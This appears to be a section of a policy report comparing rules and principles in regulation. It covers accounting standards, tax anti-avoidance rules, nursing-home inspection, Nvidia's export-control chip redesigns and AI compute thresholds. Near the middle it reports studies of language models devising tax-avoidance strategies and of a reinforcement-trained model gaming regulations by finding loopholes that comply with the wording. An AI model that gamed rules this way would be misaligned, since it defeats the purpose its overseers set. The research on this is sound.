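Formal models can identify the conditions under which one style would work better, though they cannot show how companies behave. *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) summarises a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue that includes a business, an auditor, a standard setter and investors. The business can tamper with the evidence it gives the auditor and make the auditor a side payment. In the model, the best standard combines both styles. A rule blocks a favourable report, whatever anyone argues, until the evidence passes a threshold, and beyond that the auditor's judgement decides.

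A simplified version of the trade-off needs only one inequality. Let *B* be the value to the company of a favourable report it does not deserve, *e* the strength of its real evidence and *T* the minimum strength that the rule demands. Faking each extra point of evidence costs *m*, and winning over the auditor costs *s*. The company cheats when

*m* × (*T* − *e*) + *s* < *B*.

Suppose the report is worth $3.5 million, the evidence scores 4 out of 10, the minimum is 6, and each faked point costs $1 million. If the company only had to meet the minimum, it could fake two points for $2 million and make a profit. If it also had to satisfy an auditor who would cost $2 million to corrupt, cheating would cost $4 million, more than the report is worth. If corrupting the auditor cost only $0.5 million, cheating would be profitable again, and the standard setter would have to raise the minimum above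 7 to prevent it. An honest company with evidence of 6.5 and a good case would then fail.

The researchers found that the standard setter can therefore rely more on judgement when auditors are hard to corrupt and evidence is hard to fake. Their conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. Everyone must be able to measure the strength of evidence, so that nobody disputes whether it passes the minimum, and judgement must draw on something the measurable evidence leaves out, or it would add nothing. AI developers often test their own models, which keeps *m* low. On this reasoning, a safety law should set a demanding minimum test result that cannot be waived, and use judgement only to decide whether a model that passes is safe enough.

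*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021), which has the same title as the experiments on finance chiefs, focuses on penalties instead. In its model, an entrepreneur knows a project's chance of success and wants investors to put in 1 unit of money. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds and a safer one pays 1.5, so the risky one is worth funding if its chance of success is above one half, and the safer one if it is above two thirds. A principle can apply the right benchmark to each kind of project, while a rule applies the same benchmark to both. If that benchmark were 60%, investors would turn down a risky project with a 55% chance of success, which would return 1.10 on average, and fund a safer one with a 62% chance, which would return only 0.93.

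In this model, the principle gives investors better information than the rule, but inspectors have to find out what kind of project they are looking at, so it costs more to enforce and deters less on the same budget. If penalties are low, the principle cannot work, because the regulator has to set such strict benchmarks to discourage lying that it becomes identical to the rule but more expensive to enforce. At somewhat higher penalties, the rule can still be better because it deters more, and at high penalties the principle is better. Very high penalties cause harm if inspectors make mistakes, because honest entrepreneurs also risk punishment. Entrepreneurs in the model can misreport a project but cannot redesign it to pass, so the model leaves out structuring, the main weakness of bright lines.

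Two other models are more favourable to principles. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that vague requirements can increase compliance by hiding how weak the enforcer is. A firm that breaks a clear rule and goes unpunished learns that it can do so again, whereas a firm that cuts corners under a vague requirement can't tell whether the regulator missed the breach or accepted its interpretation. That advantage probably fades once firms can compare enough cases or find out how many staff the regulator has.

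*A Theory of Principles-Based Classification* (Konvalinka, Penno and Stecher, 2020) models a company that labels each item of income or cost as recurring or one-off. The rule fixes how lasting an item must be to count as recurring. The principle requires only that everything labelled recurring be more lasting than everything labelled one-off, so the company picks its own cut-off. Investors help enforce the principle by assuming the worst that the labels allow, which pushes the company to choose informative labels. In the cases where the labels reveal the most, investors' average squared error under the principle is 8/(*n* + 1) times their error under the best possible rule, where *n* is the number of items. The two errors are equal with seven items, and with ten the principle's error is 27% smaller.

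This result holds even though the rule is perfectly enforced. But it depends on the company obeying the principle, which means someone must check that its labels are consistent, and on investors being sceptical and good at inference. Unlike investors, people affected by an unsafe AI model often have no price they can lower when a developer's safety report looks evasive.

### The race between standard setters and financial engineers

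A rule-maker who expects gaming can try to allow for it in advance. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, distinguishes the official standard from the "shadow standard" that companies actually apply. Suppose an official standard lets a company report a project as sound only if its chance of success is at least 70%. A favourable report is worth $1 million to the company, and stretching the facts costs $100,000 per percentage point. Any company with a project at 60% or better will then stretch, so 60% is the shadow standard:

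shadow standard = official standard − (gain from the report ÷ cost per point).

If the standard setter wanted 60%, the official standard of 70% achieves that, but companies that refuse to stretch face a stricter test than their rivals. If better advisers halve the cost per point, the shadow standard falls to 50%, and the official standard has to rise to 80% to bring the shadow standard back to 60%. Dye studies when this "standards creep" occurs.

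Dye, Glover and Sunder (2015), in *Financial Engineering and the Arms Race Between Accounting Standard Setters and Preparers*, add a theorem that no way of writing accounting standards can eliminate all financial engineering, their term for the efforts of managers bent on flattering their reports. A small example, much simpler than the theorem, shows why removing thresholds isn't enough. Suppose shortening a lease by *x* years costs a company $10,000 × *x*² in lost convenience, while each year removed is worth $20,000 to its managers because reported debt falls. Their net gain is

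$20,000 × *x* − $10,000 × *x*².

That is largest at one year, so they shorten the lease by a year even though there is no threshold to stay below. If the reward drops to $2,000 a year, they shorten the lease by about five weeks. The first small change to a deal costs almost nothing, so any reward for a better-looking report produces some distortion.

The conclusion depends on managers caring about the report for its own sake and being free to choose the terms of a deal. Dye and colleagues complain that accounting boards never acknowledge, in the statements of their basic concepts, that managers and standard setters want different things. They also discuss choosing standards by how much financial engineering each one leads to, which is more realistic than trying to find a standard that leads to none.

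Clarifying guidance also provides the kind of roadmap to avoidance that the SEC staff complained about, as Sunder (2011) argues in *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules*. In *Financial Reporting and Financial Engineering*, Sunder remarks that financial engineers may need less than three hours to find a way around a standard that took three years to write.

Those figures are rhetorical, but real ones can be nearly as lopsided. If companies need *a* months to get round a new standard and the board takes another *d* months to repair it, the standard works as intended for *a*/(*a* + *d*) of its life. After Enron, banks took about nine months to restructure conduits around FIN 46, and the FASB finished replacing the standard 77 months after issuing it, so the test worked as intended for those conduits for about 12% of that period. If the board could have repaired the standard within three months of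 the banks' restructuring, the share would have been 75%, and many banks might not have paid for expected-loss notes that would soon be useless.

Dye and colleagues also point to causes that better drafting cannot fix, including managers' high-powered incentives, the difficulty of auditing some transactions, and how little companies disclose about their own financial engineering. Disclosure is the easiest of these to change. If companies had to report what they restructured to stay under a threshold, the standard setter would learn about a workaround from the first firms to use it and could start fixing the rule before others copied them.

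## How broad standards are enforced in tax law and nursing-home inspection

Tax authorities, like accounting boards, have to keep up with advisers who look for ways around detailed rules. Many now back those rules with a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a principle despite its name. It lets the authority cancel the tax savings from schemes that defeat the detailed rules' purpose.

Britain long had no general anti-abuse rule for tax. Companies paid staff in gold bullion or platinum sponge to avoid National Insurance, a tax on earnings, and the government shut the schemes down one by one (*GAAR panel's first ruling*, Tax Journal, 2017). In December 2004 a minister threatened retrospective legislation. Parliament eventually passed a general rule covering arrangements made from 17 July 2013, and the first case its advisory panel decided involved gold.

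### Britain's double reasonableness test

*Dirty dozen*, from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, sets out the two stages of the British rule. An arrangement is a "tax arrangement" if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. A tax arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax law concerned. The repeated wording protects taxpayers, because a judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still allow it if someone else could reasonably defend it.

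HMRC, the British tax authority, generally cannot cancel a tax saving under the rule until an independent panel has given an opinion. Three panel members consider each case, normally within 60 days of receiving the papers. They can find that the taxpayer's course of action was reasonable, that it was not, or that they lack the information to decide. A court that later hears the dispute must consider the opinion but does not have to follow it, according to the magazine Tax Adviser.

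In the gold case, a company rewarded key employees through the purchase and sale of bullion, and the employees took on an obligation to repay the cost of the gold to a trust later. International Adviser's *Paying staff in gold ‘abnormal and contrived’* (2017) explains that the company could deduct the reward from its taxable profit, as it would deduct wages, while nobody paid income tax or National Insurance on it. For a director already paying the top rate of tax, a £100,000 salary payment would have cost about £45,000 in income tax and £15,800 in National Insurance at the rates of the time, so giving the same reward through the scheme would have saved about £60,800.

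The GAAR Advisory Panel noted in a later case about a similar scheme that the law requires it to assume it is looking at a tax arrangement. It therefore did not have to decide why the company had done this, only whether the scheme was reasonable. An employer that simply wants to reward someone has no need for bullion or for a debt to a trust, and the panel found the steps abnormal and contrived, according to Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel gives opinion gold bullion EBT scheme* (2017). It concluded unanimously that the scheme was not a reasonable course of action. A ban on paying staff in gold would not have covered platinum, but the panel's reasoning did not depend on which metal was used.

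### The American economic substance test

In 2010 Congress wrote into the tax code a doctrine that American courts had developed over decades. Under section 7701(o), a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both parts of a test:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from federal income tax.

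Suppose a company places two opposite currency bets, so that one gains whatever the other loses, and then deducts the loss. Its wealth has hardly changed, so it fails the first part of the economic substance test even if the detailed rules allow the deduction. An exporter that placed only one of the bets, to protect its foreign earnings, would pass both parts.

The two-part test applies only where the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", and under the statute, judges decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. In *Patel*, the US Tax Court held that judges must decide relevance before they apply the test, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025). The court then upheld a 40% penalty against the taxpayers.

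The penalty is normally 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, according to the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011). In *Patel* the court held that taxpayers must disclose the transaction with the tax return, not later. Liability is strict, so a taxpayer cannot escape the penalty by showing that it relied in good faith on an adviser. That removes the defence of innocent mistake, which seems to have shielded companies that broke complicated accounting standards. Britain charges a 60% penalty on arrangements made since 15 September 2016, according to AAT Comment, an accountants' news site.

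### How much the penalties deter

A taxpayer that loses must pay the tax it tried to save plus the penalty. By the deterrence inequality for principles, a scheme stops being worthwhile when

*p* × (1 + penalty rate) > 1,

where *p* is the chance that the authority notices the scheme and wins. The penalties therefore deter a purely calculating taxpayer only at quite high values of *p*:

| Penalty on the unpaid tax | Chance of a successful challenge needed to deter |
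|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% (American, disclosed) | 83% |
| 40% (American, undisclosed) | 71% |
| 60% (British) | 63% |

Advisers' fees, interest and bad publicity lower these figures somewhat, but a scheme that the authority may never notice can still be worth the risk.

The American discount for disclosure is also less generous than it looks, because disclosing a scheme draws attention to it. A taxpayer who loses owes 1.2 times the tax in total if they disclosed the scheme and 1.4 times if they didn't. If a hidden scheme has a 30% chance of being successfully challenged, disclosing it saves money on average only if that chance stays below 35%. Tax authorities therefore need a separate duty to report schemes, but Michel (2026) finds in *Indicator deep dive*, using the Tax Justice Network's latest index, that mandatory reporting is in decline.

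Nobody seems to have measured well how much these rules deter. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017), the panel had issued four opinions by December 2017, over four years after the British rule took effect, and three concerned similar gold schemes. So few cases could mean that most companies had given up on abusive schemes or that HMRC seldom used the rule. Tax Journal expected HMRC to build a record of wins against mass-marketed schemes and avoid risking defeat over large corporate deals. The gold schemes do show that the rule failed to deter some companies, although it carried no penalty of its own for its first three years.

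The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) at first restricted when its examiners could invoke the economic substance law. It has since relaxed those limits and used the law in several high-profile disputes, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. By contrast, the law article *What's in a name* calls an older regulation against abuse of partnerships "a complete failure" because tax advisers, the IRS and the courts all regularly disregard it. The article says the regulation has had "virtually no impact" on partnership tax law and urges the Treasury to revise it into a broad anti-abuse rule again.

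Courts can also decline to look past the form of a deal. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes a case in which business owners combined a tax exemption for export commissions with a type of retirement account whose growth is tax-free. The IRS thought the payments were really dividends followed by excessive contributions to the accounts, and tried to treat them that way. The appeals court allowed the savings because Congress had explicitly enacted both tax breaks.

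### What a broad backstop adds, and the problem of fair notice

Without a broad rule, tax drafters have to write detailed provisions for even the rarest transactions, because a rare transaction that gets favourable treatment becomes common once advisers notice it. A broad rule lets them write detailed provisions for common transactions and leave unusual ones to the broad rule. This fits Kaplow's point that detailed rules are worth writing only where people will use them often. A broad rule also makes finding a gap less valuable, because the tax saving may be disallowed. Disclosure requirements and penalties can't do this by themselves, because a company can disclose a scheme the law permits and still keep the tax saving.

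The usual objection to broad standards is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. A company with an honest business reason for an unusual deal may abandon it because a judge might later call it contrived. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, a Harvard journal article on the taxation of derivatives, accepts that clear lines almost always lead to new tax planning, but considers that better than leaving legitimate planners uncertain while egregious abuse often goes unpunished.

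One common reply is that companies can ask for an advance ruling, in which the authority says how it would tax a planned deal. Rulings take up expert staff, and a company can use a series of requests to find out exactly how far it may go. Another reply points to Britain, which has an independent panel and published guidance with many examples of choices that taxpayers remain free to make. A third relies on past cases. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the *New York University Law Review*, argues that more than a century of American court opinions collectively show where legal planning becomes abuse. The study offers its results to corporate lawyers as well as the government, so greater certainty also helps firms see where the limits are.

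An AI law could borrow either test, but they would catch different things. The invented developer that trimmed a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 to stay under a threshold might well pass the first part of the American test, because it trained a smaller model and so its position changed. If it had divided the original run between two subsidiaries and merged the results, it would fail, because only the paperwork would have changed. The British test could catch the trimmed run too, but only if no reasonable person could defend trimming as consistent with the law. That seems unlikely if the threshold was meant to exempt smaller models.

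### Whether inspectors can apply a principle consistently

The worry about fair notice assumes that different officials will apply the same broad words differently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested that assumption on nursing-home inspectors and were surprised by the result. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad "standards", which are principles in the sense used here. One called for a homelike environment and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors there were checking over a thousand because they also had to enforce state rules.

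In the Australian study, a government team of two or three inspectors visited each of 50 homes at the same time as an independent senior nurse, and the team and the nurse did not discuss what they found. Each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On the standard for a homelike environment, which nobody had expected inspectors to rate reliably, the team and the nurse gave the same rating in 88% of homes. The reliability coefficient for the total score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency.

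Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared this with three American studies that sent two teams to the same homes:

| American study | Homes | How far the two teams agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, about a month apart | 20 | 8% of all deficiencies found |
| Tennessee, a day apart | 21 | 25% of the regulations the first team cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, at the same time | 13 | 58% of deficiencies cited |

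Homes might have fixed some problems between the visits, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more deficiencies than the first.

The two sets of figures exaggerate the contrast because they measure different things. The Australian percentages include standards that both sides rated as met, while the American ones cover only the violations inspectors cited. If two American teams each cited 20 of 500 rules and had only five in common, they would agree on 14% of the citations but on 94% of the rules.

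Homes in the Australian study failed an average of 13 of the 31 standards. If 88% agreement was typical, both sides would have failed a home on roughly three-quarters of the standards that either side failed, which is still substantially higher than the best American figure. The Australian raters also agreed as often about failures as about passes.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite's main explanation is that nobody can check a thousand rules. After watching 44 American inspections, they concluded that inspectors first formed an overall view of what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. Their choice of rule depended on habit, professional background and how severe they wanted to be, so adding rules gave them more discretion. "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly," one inspector said. Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss the evidence on each one, and they had to explain their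 ratings to the home's managers. They could also follow up whatever looked wrong and ask residents about it, while the Americans had to work through set procedures.

Those procedures also made the inspections easier to game. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, homes would wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. Managers kept records that matched what inspectors would check, and described this as "paper compliance without real compliance". The rule-makers responded to complaints about vagueness and inconsistency by splitting broad standards into narrower ones, which gave the homes more requirements to match in their records.

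American evidence gives some reason to think the number of criteria matters more than national character. In a Wisconsin pilot, pairs of professionals rated nine nursing homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, but their ratings were not significantly related to the number of violations government inspectors had cited.

All the samples were small, however, and the Australian study compared inspectors only within the same state. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought consistency between states was a serious problem. Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because they didn't look very hard. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem the Australian visits reliably missed. The Australian industry had also helped negotiate the standards, and 93% of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on them. AI evaluators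 do not yet have comparable shared training, so a regulator that gave them 31 broad questions should not expect 88% agreement at the start.

### Software that searches for loopholes

Finding loopholes in a law used to require expensive experts. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines can now find them before lawyers do. Automated search could help companies exploit loopholes or help governments close them.

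*Shelter Check* gives a reason to expect that governments can check a new draft for loopholes more easily than anyone can search all existing law for them. If there are 100,000 existing legal texts and every scheme combines two texts, checking the draft against the others takes 100,000 comparisons, while searching the whole body of law takes about 5 billion. But existing law is full of gaps, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues warned that large accounting and law firms could more easily afford the larger search. They proposed requiring companies to report any strategy found with AI tools that the public cannot use.

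The same researchers later tested language models on American tax law in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). Two models from 2024 each tried to devise 36 tax strategies from the relevant legal texts and a taxpayer's goals. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 results would work, and one of those appeared to be new. Models have improved a great deal since, so that success rate is probably out of date. In a follow-up excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the researchers described the new strategy as "probably a loser in court" and likely to fall under existing reporting duties. A strategy can therefore satisfy the legal texts a model was given and still fail in court.

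The models were worse at identifying strategies that did not work. The researchers sabotaged one step in each of the 36 known strategies, and the three reasoning models still rated 12 to 20 of the altered versions as viable. An expert therefore has to sort the results. A company can stop once it has one good strategy, but a tax authority has to worry about all of them.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated 32 real regulations with the historical repairs removed. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to score well under the rules, without telling it to find loopholes. The model rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the repairs. Without this training, the same model found 54% when sampled repeatedly, so it may already have known about many of the loopholes from public sources. In these simulations, other models acted as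 the institutions and judged the matches.

The researchers found that multiplying the simulated penalties by as much as 20 delayed the model's first loophole but barely changed how many it found, just as a larger fine does not stop a company that is breaking no rule. When they closed each loophole with a new written restriction, later strategies often complied with the wording but used the same underlying trick.

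Liu and colleagues suggest that governments could use such a system to test draft rules, with experts checking the results. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, similarly propose public testing of every new law. They used a prototype to expose a tax loophole by simulation, though models were still poor at translating legal text into the formal rules the prototype needed. But finding a gap does not ensure that it will be closed. On drug patents, the model in Liu and colleagues' study first reproduced reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and then arrived at others that have been proposed in Congress but not passed.

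Tax authorities may also lack the staff and money to keep up. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, but 61% were still in development, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also found that later laws had taken back or blocked about two-thirds of the extra money Congress gave the IRS in 2022.

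Making loopholes easier to find therefore probably helps rule-makers most before a law takes effect and companies most afterwards. A general anti-avoidance rule reduces what companies can gain from loopholes, but someone has to apply it case by case. The British panel's opinion on one scheme can allow HMRC to act against equivalent ones, which works well when promoters sell the same scheme to many clients. If software can design a different scheme for each client, a panel that issues four opinions in four years will quickly fall behind.

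## US chip export limits and the chips designed to meet them

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China. These trade controls place no safety duties on AI developers, but they are the best-documented case of a technology company responding to a numerical threshold in AI policy, because anyone can compare the thresholds with the specifications of the chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed to fit under them.

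### The October 2022 limits

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted chips that met two tests at once:

- processing performance of 4,800 or more, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

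A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. Exporters needed a licence to send a restricted chip to China, and BIS would normally refuse one because it wanted to keep such chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800 as a substitute. *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that the A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. Its other key specifications matched the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600, but Nvidia said that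 nobody could do this with the A800. Nvidia later reduced the transfer rate of its newer H100 in the same way and sold the modified chip as the H800.

Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the slower link did slow training. An analyst told Lee that the A800 was a clear downgrade for this purpose. The slowdown depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data, so a job that fits on a single chip is unaffected. Suppose one step of training takes 100 milliseconds on A100s, including 15 for data exchange. On A800s the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds, so the step takes 7.5% longer.

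In the earlier notation, *R* was the discount customers would expect for a slower link, plus some engineering costs. *C* was the profit on Chinese sales, and Nvidia had put those sales at about $400 million for a single quarter. BIS had made *R* small by restricting only chips that met both tests. Nvidia could therefore avoid the limits by cutting either specification, and it cut link speed, which its customers would miss less.

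### The October 2023 revision

BIS responded after a year, announcing in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping the transfer-rate test to "close loopholes". The new rules restricted any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, regardless of its transfer rate. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) told clients that they would cover the A800 and H800, which had been just outside the old rules.

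BIS also expected that a maker could get around the limits by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones, which a buyer could then wire together. The bureau's second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added "performance density", or processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If Nvidia had cut an A100 into three, each piece would have had a processing performance of only 1,664 but kept the A100's density of about 6.0. The new rule would have restricted these pieces, because it covered any data-centre chip with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

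BIS created a second tier below these limits for data-centre chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping such a chip to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

BIS also exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were "not designed or marketed" for data centres, so that the controls would not spread to ordinary consumer chips as these improved. The exemption depends partly on a judgement about what a chip is for.

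Nvidia's answer was the H20. The table compares it with the earlier chips, using rounded figures for density and for the H800's score.

| | Processing performance | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Restricted by 2022 rule | Restricted by 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | no | yes |
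| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | no | no |

The H20 fell about 1% below the 2,400 threshold and about 9% below the density threshold of 3.2, so Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS. According to TweakTown, a hardware news site, Nvidia had planned to launch the chip on 16 November 2023, the day before the new rule took effect, but then postponed the launch.

The 2022 rules worked as intended against Nvidia's chips for about one of the thirteen months before their replacement took effect. That is 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the accounting rule on bank conduits.

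### Why the H20 still sold

Meeting the second limit required a much larger cut in performance than meeting the first. The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100, while the H20 had about 85% less than the H100. A Chinese developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100, which is a real handicap in training.

To write each new token (a word or part of one), a chip running a finished model has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it is serving only a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and extra processing power goes unused. Neither rule limited memory speed, and the 2022 transfer-rate test expressly excluded links to the kind of memory that holds a model while it runs.

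The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, and the H100 about 3.35. If a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 at most 48. The H20, which Nvidia had weakened for China, could therefore generate text for a single user nearly a fifth faster than the H100, which Nvidia was not allowed to sell there. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once or reading long documents, because those jobs need more arithmetic. Because BIS had dropped the transfer-rate test, Nvidia could also give the H20 a fast link again.

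BIS may not have seen this as a gap. Its explanation of the 2023 rule is mostly about training advanced models, and the H20 was poor at that. But a military or surveillance agency also has to run its models, so the rule covered only part of what BIS said it was worried about.

### Avoidance or compliance

Officials often described Nvidia's redesigns as evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the density test as a way to stop "technical workarounds", and said it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits were "nearly comparable" to restricted chips for training AI models. In December 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips a second time, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo criticised the company by name. Fortune (2023) reported her saying that if Nvidia designed another chip around the limits and it let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

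Nvidia described the same conduct as compliance, telling Reuters in 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a 2023 interview that the company's first duty was to comply and that it had redesigned its products to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Huang says export compliance comes first in China sales*.

Some official statements support Nvidia. Raimondo conceded that designing chips to fall just below the limit was how export controls had traditionally worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*. When a commenter argued that exporters' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". It also said it wanted to interfere as little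 as possible with civilian trade with China. A rule with that aim has to let companies sell some chips, and it is hard to blame a company for asking which ones.

Exporters had also asked for clear lines. The 2022 rule covered items "elsewhere" on the control list that matched the performance of restricted chips, and commenters objected that many exporters could not apply this catch-all wording. BIS replaced the wording with nine named categories. It also rewrote the performance formula, because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". Accounting boards also made their rules more detailed after similar requests.

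Nvidia deliberately designed all three chips around the rules and would have designed them differently if BIS had set the thresholds elsewhere, so these were not cases of technology advancing past a threshold. But structuring also requires that the substance stay the same. The A800 and H800 fit that description well, because buyers got nearly the same chip for nearly the same work. The H20 fits it only for running models. For training, "compliance" is the fairer word, because the government got most of the reduction it had asked for.

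Nvidia broke no rule in any of these cases, and BIS could have foreseen the A800. Before publishing its two tests, BIS could have asked which change would most easily bring an A100 below either one, and how much a Chinese buyer would lose as a result. An AI regulator could ask its engineers the same questions about any threshold, including one based on training compute.

### From a line to licences

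Raimondo wanted to rely less on a fixed limit. She proposed a continuous dialogue in which officials would tell companies which capabilities they meant to deny China, and government engineers would work through the details with the companies' engineers. This is close to a principle, and she meant to enforce it by threatening to change the limit overnight. If Nvidia had believed the threat, it would have had little reason to pay for another redesign.

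The threat turned out to be weak. After talks between Raimondo and Huang, the Commerce Department said Nvidia could sell AI chips to China for general commercial use, though not the most powerful ones, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp. The government did not stop H20 exports until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning and under a new president. The chip was still below the 2023 thresholds. Three months later the Trump administration told Nvidia it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By late 2025 Nvidia had H20 licences but still could not ship its newer Blackwell chips to China, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

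Officials then began to approve sales of the H200, a chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China and that scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. Chips over the limit still needed a licence, but officials no longer refused applications almost automatically. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 list approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approved chips include 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba.

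Approvals are a poor guide to deliveries. The committee's records cover licences from December 2025 to May 2026 and mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first H200s in August under import licences granted case by case, and most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

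### What the change cost in predictability

With a published threshold, Nvidia could design a chip knowing that it could sell it, at least until BIS changed the rule. Under licensing, it could not forecast even the next quarter's sales to China. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Its November forecast of $130 billion also left China out, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Licensing is only partly to blame, since Nvidia could not predict Beijing's decisions either.

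Policy can also change with the people in charge. ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress poised to tighten the chip controls. A company planning a chip for 2028 has to guess which will prevail.

Licensing does have an advantage against gaming. Officials can limit how many chips each buyer receives, which a threshold on a single chip cannot do, and a chip maker gains little by lowering a specification by 1% if someone will review the sale anyway. But the company then has more reason to try to influence the reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Outsiders could use a distributor's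 website to check the A800 against the 2022 rule within days of its appearance, but they learned the details of the H200 licences only when a congressional committee chose to publish them, about six months after the last approvals on its list.

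## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws impose duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of operations. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate training compute before they start. In comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI supported thresholds because they help keep a policy narrow and proportionate. It also warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

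### Counting the operations

A dense language model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on every token of text. The usual estimate for such a model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

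| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 10^25 | 150 billion | 11 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Just over 10^26 | 500 billion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The developer of the larger model could get under 10^26 by training on 33 trillion tokens instead of 35 trillion, which would probably make little difference to what the model can do. For comparison, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, free to download since 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25.

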